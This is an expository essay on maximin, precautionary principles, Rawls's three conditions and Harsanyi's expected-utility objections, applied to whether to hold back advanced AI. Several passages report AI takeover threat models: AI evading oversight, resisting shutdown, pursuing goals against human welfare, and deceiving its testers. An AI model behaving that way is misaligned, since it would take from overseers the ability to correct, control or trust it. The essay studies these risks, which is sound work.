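# Maximin and precautionary rules for decisions about catastrophic AI risk

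## The choice about advanced AI and the rules for making it

Maximin is a rule from decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to. A person who follows it when outcomes are uncertain chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is better than that of any other option. Philosophers and lawyers have used maximin to defend precautionary principles, which are rules that call for or permit protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. Some writers now want to apply maximin to artificial intelligence. An article in Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis of security policy, presents AI as a prime example of a technology for which regulators should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

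The worst case is an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that this could happen. Evolution probably has not produced the highest possible intelligence, and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain, so people could in principle build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. They may do so fairly soon, although Häggström accepts that the timing is open to reasonable debate. Unless the developers manage to give such a machine goals that fit human values, it may form other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Official and scientific bodies also take the possibility seriously. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew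 on more than 100 experts and on an advisory panel with members nominated by 29 nations. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control may occur if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its research priorities.

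### Options, states and outcomes

A decision problem has options, which are the things the chooser can do, and states of the world, which are possible situations the chooser can't control and doesn't know to be actual or not. A decision table has a row for each option, a column for each state, and in each cell the outcome of that option in that state.

Häggström's paper opens with a small problem of this kind. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. In one state of the world the car would clear the gap, and in the other it would crash. Jumping saves five minutes in the first state and kills all four people in the second, while waiting loses five minutes in both. The passenger puts the chance of a crash at 1% and chooses to wait.

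Häggström compares the taxi driver with a company deciding whether to release a powerful new AI model (GPT-5, which was then about to appear) and finds three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the catastrophe, the stakes are far larger, and the company has not asked the people whose lives it may be risking. Häggström thinks all three strengthen the case for restraint. But the larger stakes also include a larger possible gain, since advanced AI could do a great deal of good, whereas five minutes are worth almost nothing. A chooser who refuses the gamble therefore gives up more.

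### Risk and uncertainty

Which rules a chooser can use depends on whether the chooser has probabilities for the states. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where the chooser can give the outcomes probabilities, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past cases, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty", which later writers call Knightian uncertainty, for situations where the chooser cannot. Knight thought this usually happens because the situation is close to unique, so there is no group of similar cases to count. The first appearance of machines more capable than humans would be such a situation.

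Knight also conceded a point that weakens the distinction as a guide to action. When a person faces a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person turns an opinion into odds and treats them like any other odds. Knight doubted that sensible people often see a case as wholly isolated, since most gains and losses average out over a lifetime, but allowed an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. A choice that could end in human extinction falls under this exception. Knight's account describes what people do, though, and leaves open whether they are right to do it.

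John Maynard Keynes (1921) argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. In his view, when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain need not be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not, and a walker's decision about whether to take an umbrella would be arbitrary. In "The General Theory of Employment", Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette with matters such as the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that people still have to act, and so behave as if they had a proper calculation behind them.

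Many real cases fall between ordinary risk and complete uncertainty. Under bounded uncertainty, the chooser knows only that a probability lies within a range. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a continuum on which a range from 1.99% to 2% is close to ordinary risk and a range from 1% to 99% is close to complete uncertainty. Even under complete uncertainty, in this sense, the chooser can list the possible outcomes. Sunstein reserves the word "ignorance" for cases where the chooser cannot list them.

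### Expected utility and maximin

Expected utility is the standard rule for situations of risk. "Utility" here is a number for how good an outcome is from the chooser's point of view. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, sets out the procedure. The chooser multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of reaching it, adds up the products for each option, and selects the option with the highest total. For an option with *n* possible outcomes,

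expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

where each *p* is a probability, each *u* is the utility of the matching outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. The sum cannot start without the probabilities. Where there are no frequencies to count, the usual remedy is to use subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly the chooser believes that each state is the true one.

Maximin does without probabilities for the states. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the idea in 1939, in a version for losses, as the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) records. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, later built a general theory around it. One of Wald's illustrations is the inspection of manufactured goods. A lot contains an unknown proportion of defective units, checking every unit would cost too much, and the inspector has to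 accept or reject the lot after looking at a sample. For every procedure the inspector might follow, and for every possible proportion of defectives, Wald's method gives an average loss, which includes both the cost of sampling and the cost of wrong decisions. (Wald's name for this average loss is "risk", which is not Knight's sense of the word.)

If the inspector knew how probable each proportion was, the best procedure would be the one with the lowest average loss overall, which is the expected utility rule applied to losses. Often the inspector does not know this. For that case, Wald proposed finding the largest average loss each procedure could have across all possible proportions, then using the procedure for which this largest loss is smallest. Statisticians call this rule minimax, and the same rule applied to gains is maximin. Wald's rule still uses probabilities for what a random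 sample will contain, but it assigns none to the possible states of the world.

Wald claimed only that the rule seemed, in general, a reasonable solution when the prior probabilities of the states do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. He also compared the problem to a game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the procedure. He admitted that Nature does not want to harm the experimenter, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The comparison illustrates the rule more than it justifies it, because someone who knows there is no opponent needs another reason to plan for the worst.

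### A worked example

A small decision table shows how the two rules differ over AI. The options are to *proceed*, which means developing more powerful AI at full pace, or to *hold back*, which means delaying or forgoing it until a safety standard is met. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and run from 0 for an AI catastrophe to 100 for a future with advanced AI under human control.

| Option | Humans can control advanced AI | Humans cannot control advanced AI | Worst outcome |
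|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A maximin chooser looks only at the last column. The worst outcome of proceeding is 0 and the worst outcome of holding back is 60, so the chooser holds back. The 60 is the guaranteed minimum, the least a chooser can get by following maximin.

An expected-utility chooser also needs the probability *p* that humans cannot control advanced AI, which in this table equals the probability that proceeding ends in catastrophe. The expected utility of proceeding is 100 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 100 − 100*p*. Holding back is worth 60 whatever *p* is. Proceeding is therefore better when 100 − 100*p* is greater than 60, or when *p* is below 40%. If *p* is 10%, for instance, proceeding has an expected utility of 90, so the chooser proceeds.

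That threshold depends on the value of holding back. Suppose that waiting loses very little, so holding back is worth 95. Proceeding is then better only when 100 − 100*p* is greater than 95, so the threshold falls to 5%. The chooser who proceeded at 10% now holds back. Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do if one expects to lose much more by waiting.

The maximin chooser holds back in both versions of the table, and would do so even if holding back were worth only 1. At that value, an expected-utility chooser would proceed at any probability of catastrophe below 99%. The maximin choice doesn't depend on how much the chooser gives up for safety, which is a large part of why the philosopher John Rawls thought the rule reasonable only under certain conditions.

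The two rules are nevertheless related. Wald showed that, under fairly weak mathematical restrictions, the minimax choice also has the highest expected utility under the least favourable set of probabilities, the set that leaves even a well-informed chooser worst off. In the first table, those are the probabilities that put catastrophe at 40% or higher, since at any lower figure the chooser could expect more than 60 by proceeding. The maximin chooser therefore acts like an expected-utility chooser who thinks catastrophe is at least 40% likely. When holding back is worth 95, the figure is 5%. A critic of maximin can object that its followers are relying on a probability after all, and without evidence for it. A defender can reply that the match is only arithmetic, and that people who hold back because they have no estimate do not thereby come to believe that catastrophe is 40% likely.

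A range of probabilities sometimes settles the choice as clearly as an exact probability would. If *p* is known only to lie between 1% and 10%, expected utility favours proceeding when holding back is worth 60, because the whole range is below the threshold. When holding back is worth 95, the threshold is 5%, which falls within the range, so expected utility doesn't settle the choice until the chooser narrows the range or adds another principle.

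The table also simplifies the choice. It has a single chooser deciding for everyone, but in practice several companies and governments develop AI, and one may proceed while another waits. It treats holding back as perfectly safe. It has only two states, but the real possibilities include AI that people can control for a time, or only at great expense.

### Three versions of holding back

People who favour holding back can have quite different policies in mind, and the flat 60 in the table does not suit them all equally well. Some would never build AI beyond a certain level of power. Others want a delay of fixed length, such as the six-month moratorium that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposed in a 2023 open letter. Others want a delay until a standard is met. The signers of the institute's October 2025 statement want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable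 than humans, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* treats this position as a real departure from the 2023 letter.

Retellings can easily omit the condition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions only a "ban" in its headline, although the article later gives the safety condition. The difference matters considerably for the choice of a decision rule, as another set of illustrative numbers shows.

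| Version of holding back | Humans can control advanced AI | Humans cannot control advanced AI | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never building | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed delay in which nobody learns anything useful | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay until a reliable standard is met | 95 | 60 | 60 |

Never building advanced AI permanently gives up its gains in both states of the world. A fixed delay gives up little, but it ends on schedule regardless of what researchers have learned. If they have learned nothing, development resumes and the catastrophe still happens, six months later. The worst outcome of a delay is then as bad as the worst outcome of proceeding, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the delay. The case for a fixed delay therefore depends on what people would do with the time.

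Delaying advanced AI until it meets a standard brings the gains late if humans can control it, because developers eventually meet the standard. This outcome has a utility of 95 in the table. If humans cannot control it, nobody meets the standard and the delay becomes permanent, with a utility of 60. The expected utility of this policy is 95 − 35*p*. Proceeding beats it only when *p* is below about 8%, but beats never building whenever *p* is below 40%. An argument against a permanent ban may therefore be weak against a conditional one. These figures assume that an uncontrollable system would fail the standard. Häggström doubts that the tests AI companies now run before release come close to such a standard, because no finite set of tests can cover every situation the model will meet in use, and a capable model might deceive its testers. If the standard is unreliable, the 60 in the last row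 could be 0.

Anyone who wants to use maximin to make the choice must first state the rule exactly, along with the conditions that make it reasonable, and then check those conditions against what people know about AI. If the conditions hold only in part, as they would under bounded uncertainty, the chooser must decide whether to use maximin or another rule. The chooser must also limit which threats count. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and a person who treated that possibility like every other worst case might never cross a street.

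## Rawls's three conditions for reasoning by maximin

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition) sets out three conditions under which following maximin is reasonable. Rawls was writing about how a just society should arrange its main institutions, not about technology, and he used maximin at only one step of the argument.

### The original position

Rawls uses a thought experiment, which he calls the original position, to work out what fair terms would be. He imagines a meeting at which people (the "parties") must agree unanimously and permanently on the principles of justice for their society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their own class, wealth, race, gender, talents, religion or attitude to risk, but all of them know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. A person who doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor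 can't slant the principles towards the rich.

The parties compare sets of principles of justice in pairs. Rawls thinks they would choose his two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The main rival is the principle of average utility, under which a society arranges its institutions to maximize average welfare. Rawls argues that this could mean restricting a minority's liberties if the majority gained enough.

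Rawls noted that his two principles are those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy would assign their place. He added that the parties have no such enemy and should not reason from false premises. Like Wald, who knew that Nature was not an opponent, he needed another reason to plan for the worst. He found it in three features of the parties' situation, which he borrowed from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965).

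### The three conditions

Rawls warned that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought choosing by expected gain was most natural, so a person needs a special reason to do anything else.

Rawls's first condition, the probability condition, is that "a knowledge of likelihoods is impossible, or at best extremely insecure". Maximin ignores probabilities, so anyone who has good estimates and still uses it discards useful information. Rawls thought people should be especially sceptical of weak probability estimates when a decision is fundamental and they will have to justify it to others. The parties in the original position satisfy this condition because, behind the veil of ignorance, they have no basis for judging what kind of society they live in or what place they hold in it.

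The gains condition is that the chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain" above the guaranteed minimum. If this condition is not met, maximin could require people to give up something they value highly. Rawls thinks the parties meet it because his two principles already guarantee equal liberties and an adequate share of resources, and the parties would not risk their liberties for more wealth.

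The unacceptable-outcome condition is that "the rejected alternatives have outcomes that one can hardly accept". If the worst outcome were merely disappointing, there would be little reason to give it so much weight. In the original position, the outcome to fear is a society that takes away some people's basic liberties. Freedom of conscience is the clearest example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls held that people who would gamble with their right to practise their religion for uncertain benefits do not take their convictions seriously.

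Rawls wrote that these features "work most effectively in combination", and that the model case for maximin is one in which all three hold to the highest degree. One of his own examples shows what goes wrong without them. A chooser has two options and does not know which of two states is the actual one:

| Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | *n* |
| B | 1/*n* | 1 |

A maximin chooser takes B however large *n* is, because 1/*n* is always more than 0. When *n* is 1,000, the chooser gives up a chance at 1,000 to be sure of at least 0.001. Rawls accepted that at some point this becomes irrational. The chooser has no probabilities, but A's possible gain is large and its worst outcome is hardly worse than B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the chooser needs 1/*n* to stay alive. The numbers in the table are the same, but the 0 now stands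 for death, so B becomes a sensible choice. Whether maximin is reasonable therefore depends on what the outcomes mean to the chooser, which a table of amounts may not show.

### Maximin and the difference principle

The difference principle is the part of Rawls's second principle that concerns the least advantaged. Economists often call it "maximin" too, a name Rawls avoided. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) told an audience of economists that the standard for judging distributions and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the standard that did not depend on the rule.

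Suppose that one society has three equally large groups with living standards of 20, 50 and 90, and another has three with 30, 40 and 50. If both protect the basic liberties and fair opportunity, the difference principle favours the second society, although its average is lower. This comparison involves no uncertainty, and a third of the people in each society live in its worst position. A person who uses maximin as a rule of choice compares possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and it may not be the worst.

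The difference principle can count against an AI policy for reasons unrelated to the risk of catastrophe. For example, a country might develop AI that people control perfectly well but that still leaves its poorest citizens worse off. Accepting the difference principle also does not, by itself, give someone a reason to hold back because of a possible AI catastrophe.

Rawls later separated the difference principle from the maximin rule still further. In a reply to the economists Sidney Alexander and Richard Musgrave, Rawls (1974) divided his argument into two comparisons, which he developed in *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001). The first compares his two principles with average utility alone, and maximin helps to decide it. The second compares them with a view that also protects the basic liberties and fair opportunity, includes a minimum standard of living, and uses average utility only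 for what remains. Rawls did not use maximin in this second comparison. He called the resemblance between the difference principle and the maximin rule "misleading", and said that his failure to explain this in *A Theory of Justice* was a serious fault.

The second comparison matters for AI because the rival option also guarantees a minimum. If an option has no outcome that people could hardly accept, there is little case for using maximin to reject it. If developers found a way to proceed that reliably excluded catastrophe, an argument for holding back would have to rest on something other than maximin.

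### How much weight each condition carries

In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that the parties should maximise expected utility instead. Rawls replied that he had never proposed maximin for all cases of uncertainty, and agreed with Harsanyi that using it that way would be irrational. He called maximin "a useful heuristic rule of thumb" for the special circumstances of the original position. He also denied that the parties are unusually timid, saying that their caution comes from their responsibility as trustees for other people's most important interests.

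Rawls also restated the conditions, this time as matters of degree.

| Condition | *A Theory of Justice* | *Justice as Fairness* | When it holds fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Knowledge of probabilities is impossible or very insecure | The parties have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities | The idea of probability does not even apply |
| Gains | The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum | The guaranteed minimum is quite satisfactory | The minimum is completely satisfactory |
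| Unacceptable outcomes | The rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept | The other options have worst outcomes well below the minimum | Those outcomes are far below it and intolerable |

The largest change is in the weight of the probability condition. Rawls gave it "a relatively minor role" in the first comparison and said the crucial requirement is that the other two hold to a high degree. If the unacceptable-outcome condition holds fully and the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory, maximin is a sensible guide "so long as the first condition at least partially obtains". He did not say to what extent the probability condition must hold.

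The exact probability of catastrophe can matter little when the gains condition very nearly holds. In the illustrative AI example, holding back was worth 60 and the threshold was a 40% chance of catastrophe, so an expected-utility chooser needs to know whether the true figure is 10% or 50%. If holding back is worth 99.9 instead, the threshold falls to 0.1%. An expected-utility chooser who is confident that the danger is above that threshold will hold back, whether the true figure is 1% or 50%. But the same chooser would still proceed given reliable evidence that the danger was one in a million, and the probability condition is there to exclude evidence of that kind.

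This brings maximin close to expected utility, and Rawls accepted much of the point. He considered a utilitarian who draws a curve of how well off people are under different institutions, with a steep fall below the guaranteed minimum and almost no rise above it. Someone who maximised average utility on that curve could also choose Rawls's principles. Rawls replied that the curve gets its shape from an ideal of citizens as free and equal, not from what people actually prefer. He added that almost any view of justice can be written as maximising some suitably adjusted function. For AI, much of the dispute about maximin is therefore about the shape of the curve, that is, how much worse a catastrophe is than the guaranteed minimum and how much better a successful future would be.

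The new wording of the gains condition is easier to satisfy than the old one, since people can find their lives quite satisfactory and still care a great deal about a cure for a disease. Rawls could treat the two wordings as nearly the same because the gains he had in mind were mostly extra wealth and social advantage, and people would have to risk their basic liberties to get them. He also argued at length that his minimum was a good one, partly because a society that settles basic liberties once and for all no longer has to fight over which religions to tolerate. Anyone who applies the condition to AI should use the older, stricter wording or explain why a satisfactory minimum makes the possible gains unimportant.

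Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a reliable probability. Rawls required beliefs about probabilities to rest on established facts or well-supported beliefs. His example is whether a society that could sustain a democracy will have the political will to do so. Germany between 1870 and 1945 had an educated population and a developed economy, but in his view it lacked that will. History contains more aristocracies and dictatorships than democracies, yet Rawls doubted that anyone could turn this into a probability that would help the parties. He acknowledged that people who treat all probabilities as degrees of belief would reject his requirement. They can assign a probability to almost anything, so for them the probability condition would rarely, if ever, hold. On Rawls's terms, an expert's guess about the probability of AI catastrophe doesn't show that the condition fails unless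 good evidence supports the guess.

### From principles of justice to a policy on AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later based a precautionary principle on the three conditions, and others have applied them to particular technologies. Some of the reasons for using maximin in the original position do not apply in these other settings.

The most important loss is Rawls's reason for assuming ignorance. He denied the parties knowledge of probabilities because he wanted their choice to be fair, and knowing their own position would have biased it. A government deciding about AI has no comparable reason to ignore evidence. It can commission research, test systems and learn from accidents. Its ignorance depends on the available evidence, which may change, and anyone who appeals to that ignorance has to show that it exists.

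The choice in the original position is also permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that maximin is usually a poor strategy for people who will have chances to recover their losses, but the parties are setting the conditions for every later choice in their lives and can never renegotiate. In AI policy, human extinction would be irreversible, but a government can usually lift a moratorium. This difference favours caution about steps that could end in catastrophe. It also makes a permanent ban harder to defend than a delay until a standard is met, since the delay keeps the decision open.

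Rawls's argument also depends on the difference between a choice and an agreement. People who merely choose can take a chance and try to recover if it turns out badly, but the parties are promising to live by their principles for good, so they must not accept terms they might be unable to honour. Rawls called this problem the "strains of commitment". This part of his case does not apply to ordinary policy decisions, which involve no such promise.

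Rawls could also set aside cases like the table with 1/*n*, because he argued that a society with equal liberties and fair opportunity would not produce such lopsided choices. A regulator has no similar reason to rule them out. One policy may have a slightly better worst case than another but cost vastly more, and a regulator who follows maximin without checking Rawls's conditions would have to choose it.

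Other parts of Rawls's argument apply quite well outside the original position, to decisions made by officials. Officials, like the parties in the original position, act as trustees for people who have to live with the result, and they owe those people a justification. Häggström's complaint that AI companies have not asked the people whose lives they may be risking strengthens this point. A person also doesn't have to be timid to want protection against ruin, since even people who enjoy taking risks have good reason to insure their homes.

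### Existential risk in the original position

Rawls did not discuss existential risk, but his framework can be applied to it directly. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons define existential risks as risks of catastrophes that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Extinction would do this, and so would a worldwide tyranny from which people could never recover. An AI catastrophe that caused either one would fit the definition.

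Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties would care greatly about the risk of catastrophe. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and no generation would want its predecessors to have been careless with its existence. Rawls also accepted that a society must meet people's basic needs before its liberties can be worth much to them, and a catastrophe would leave those needs unmet. Porter and Gibbons add that even self-interested parties would have reason to worry. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and they think a generation would be greatly concerned even if the real figure were ten times lower.

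Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to let societies try political systems without equal voting rights, provided that these protect the other liberties. Their reason is that democracies may not always be best at reducing existential risk, because voters are often poorly informed and politicians tend to think in the short term. They do not use maximin to reach this conclusion, nor do they argue for holding back on AI. They list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, among the dangers whose status as existential risks is disputed. That dispute matters because Rawls lets the parties use only general facts that are well established and not controversial.

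The argument helps with one of the three conditions. If it is right, people can regard an existential catastrophe as unacceptable for reasons that Rawls would recognise, without adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live. It doesn't support the other two conditions, that the gains from AI are unimportant and that its dangers have no reliable probabilities. Since the parties would want to reduce existential risk as a whole, they would have to consider how holding back on AI affects the other dangers in Ord's total.

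### A checklist for applying the conditions

Someone who claims that Rawls's conditions support holding back on AI needs to do the following:

1. **Name the options.** State which version of holding back is under discussion, and explain why no available way of proceeding would exclude a catastrophe.
2. **Examine the evidence on probability.** Show that it supports neither a reliable figure nor a range narrow enough to settle the choice, and say what new evidence would change this.
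3. **Establish the guaranteed minimum.** Describe what life would be like under holding back, including for the people it would leave worst off, and show that people can count on getting at least this much.
4. **Account for the gains.** Explain why the people affected have little reason to care about what they would give up, including any medical benefits.
5. **Compare the worst outcomes.** Show that a catastrophe is a realistic result of each rejected option, and that holding back has no outcome that is nearly as bad.
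6. **Say how fully each condition holds.** If the evidence on probability is only partly unreliable, the case for maximin needs a satisfactory minimum and a very large gap between that minimum and the outcomes to be avoided.

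## Harsanyi's case for expected utility and the replies

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin was the wrong rule even for the situation Rawls had designed for it. Harsanyi describes two schools of thought about choice under uncertainty. Maximin and similar rules had the most support from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists realised that following them often leads to decisions nobody would accept. The Bayesian school then became dominant. Bayesians use subjective probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and recommend maximising expected utility in every case. If they are right, a person deciding about AI doesn't need Rawls's conditions, and should estimate the probability of catastrophe as well as possible and use it to calculate which option has the highest expected utility.

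### The job in Chicago

In Harsanyi's main example, a person living in New York receives two job offers at once. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so the person would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Harsanyi gave no numbers, so the values below are illustrative, with 0 for death and 100 for the good job. They match the earlier table about proceeding with AI or holding back.

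| Option | The plane lands safely | The plane crashes | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Chicago job | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the New York job | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A maximin chooser takes the New York job. But if the chance of a crash is one in a million, the expected utility of the Chicago job is 100 × 0.999999, or 99.9999, almost 40 more than that of the New York job. An expected-utility chooser takes the Chicago job, and would do so at any chance of a crash below 40%.

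The maximin chooser would still stay in New York if the chance of a crash were one in a trillion, and would fly only if a crash were impossible. Harsanyi thought this was the rule's basic fault. It breaks what he called a continuity requirement, because the decision depends entirely on one event no matter how unlikely that event becomes. He added that people who took maximin seriously could never drive over a bridge, because it might collapse, or get married, because the marriage might end in disaster.

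Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but he claimed that this happens only when the maximin choice has an expected utility equal or close to that of the best available option. When the two rules lead to very different results, he thought, expected utility is always the reasonable one. A few examples can't prove a claim that general. To refute it, defenders of maximin need to find a case where the rules disagree sharply and maximin gives the better answer.

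### Acting as if the worst were nearly certain

Harsanyi thought a person couldn't defend the New York choice by saying that they have no idea how likely a crash is and so refuse to assign it a probability. In his view, anyone who follows maximin acts as though the worst possibility had a probability of "one (or nearly one)". If their decision turns out to be foolish because it greatly overestimated the danger, they face the consequences even if they never stated a probability.

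Harsanyi's diagnosis is too strong for a single decision. Wald's result implies that a person who turns down the Chicago job in the table acts like someone who thinks a crash is at least 40% likely, which is far from certain. That figure approaches 100% only as the New York job becomes nearly as bad as death. A maximin chooser would take the New York job even then, so Harsanyi's description of someone who treats catastrophe as nearly certain fits a person who follows the rule in every case. It doesn't fit a government that holds back on AI once, giving up moderate benefits.

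### Why Bayesians see a probability behind every choice

Harsanyi's confidence that everyone uses probabilities came from a mathematical result, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If a person's choices satisfy a few postulates of rationality, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Harsanyi quotes two of the postulates. One is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The other is that a chance of a more valuable prize is better than the same chance of a less valuable one. He describes the remaining postulates as more technical but just as compelling.

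On this view, people's decisions reveal the probabilities they assign, so they don't need to look up a probability before deciding. Harsanyi illustrates this by offering someone a free choice between two bets on an election, one that pays $100 if candidate X wins and one that pays $100 if X loses. Refusing both would be irrational, since a chance of $100 is better than none. A person who bets on X must think X has at least a 50% chance of winning, and one who bets against X must think the chance is at most 50%. Further bets would narrow the figure. For example, if someone would rather bet on X than on drawing a red ball from an urn where 60 of the 100 balls are red, but would rather bet on the urn if 70 were red, they give X a chance of between 60% and 70%.

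If Savage is right, a rational person always has probabilities, even if ignorance makes them poor ones, so Rawls's probability condition never holds.

A maximin chooser does badly when betting on this election. Either bet could pay nothing, and refusing both pays nothing, so maximin gives the chooser no reason to accept a free chance of $100. A rule for ties could fix this, but it would not help if Harsanyi also offered $1 for certain. The maximin chooser would prefer the $1 to a bet on X and to a bet against X. If $100 is worth more than twice as much to this person as $1, no single probability of X's winning can explain both choices, because either X's winning or X's losing must be at least 50% likely.

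A Bayesian would take this as proof that the maximin chooser is irrational. It also shows that Harsanyi's diagnosis is not literally true, because no single belief about the election explains the behaviour. The chooser would have to be nearly certain that X will lose when considering one bet and nearly certain that X will win when considering the other. The better objection is that maximin violates the postulates, so its defenders have to say which one they reject and why.

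### Equal chances and average utility

Harsanyi's own proposal was to keep something like the original position but have people maximise expected utility in it. He distinguished between personal and moral preferences. A wealthy person who prefers capitalism because it made them wealthy has expressed a personal preference. To express a moral one, they would have to choose as if they had the same chance of being anyone in the society, from the best-off person to the worst-off. In a society of *n* people, that chance is 1/*n* for each position, so

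expected utility = (1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*

The right-hand side is the average utility of the society's members. A person who chooses this way will therefore always prefer the society with the higher average, and maximizing average utility is the principle Rawls wanted the parties to reject. The two societies used earlier to explain the difference principle show the disagreement. If their living standards also measure utility, the society with groups at 20, 50 and 90 has an average of 53.3, and the one with groups at 30, 40 and 50 has an average of 40. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first society and a maximin chooser takes the second.

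Harsanyi had two reasons for making the chances equal. One was the principle of insufficient reason, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. Rawls agreed that equal probabilities were sensible if people in complete ignorance used probabilities at all, but he objected to using any that did not rest on evidence. Harsanyi's other reason was moral, since equal chances give equal weight to everyone's interests. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, reads Harsanyi as suggesting that morality may even require equal chances.

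Rawls also argued that people could more easily justify a maximin choice to their descendants. Harsanyi thought such a choice would be harder to justify. Descendants who went without a life-saving drug because their ancestors gave undue priority to the worst-off person would have a legitimate complaint. People who die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured could make a similar complaint about holding back its development. The comparison is imperfect, because Harsanyi's complaint comes from people who did worse so that someone else could do slightly better. Human extinction would leave everyone in the worst position, so protecting against it does not favour one group at the expense of the rest.

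In another of Harsanyi's examples, which concerns the difference principle, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls replied that his principle applied to a society's main institutions and not to small-scale decisions. Harsanyi found this astonishing, since a government that divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same problem. He asked what number of people could make the difference. The case involves no uncertainty, so it has little bearing on maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. But his question is fair to ask of anyone who defends maximin for AI by pointing to the size of the decision. They need to name some other feature,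 such as that nobody could recover from a mistake.

### The charge of infinite risk aversion

A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed result to a gamble with the same average result. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, the economist Richard Musgrave objected that people would choose maximin only if their risk aversion were infinite. Musgrave thought this unlikely, because even when the stakes are high, people may accept a lower guaranteed minimum for larger gains.

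The economist Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, called concern with the worst outcome "an extreme form of risk aversion" and showed how maximin emerges from average utility as caution increases. Let *U* be a positive number for how good each position in a society is, and let *a* measure the chooser's risk aversion, so that a larger *a* means more caution. With equal chances of each position, the chooser ranks societies by

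*W* = [(*U*₁⁻ᵃ + *U*₂⁻ᵃ + … + *U*ₙ⁻ᵃ)/*n*]^(−1/*a*)

Arrow's version leaves out the division by *n*, which doesn't affect the ranking. With the division, *W* is easier to interpret because it is the guaranteed living standard that the chooser would find exactly as good as the gamble. As *a* grows without limit, *W* approaches the living standard of the worst-off person. The results for the two societies are as follows.

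| Risk aversion | Groups at 20, 50 and 90 | Groups at 30, 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| *a* = 1 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| *a* = 10 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| *a* = 100 | 20.2 | 30.3 |
| Maximin | 20 | 30 |

The chooser already prefers the second society when *a* is 1. A person with ordinary caution can therefore agree with maximin about a particular choice. Infinite risk aversion is needed only to agree with it in every case, including those where the worst outcomes barely differ and the gains are enormous.

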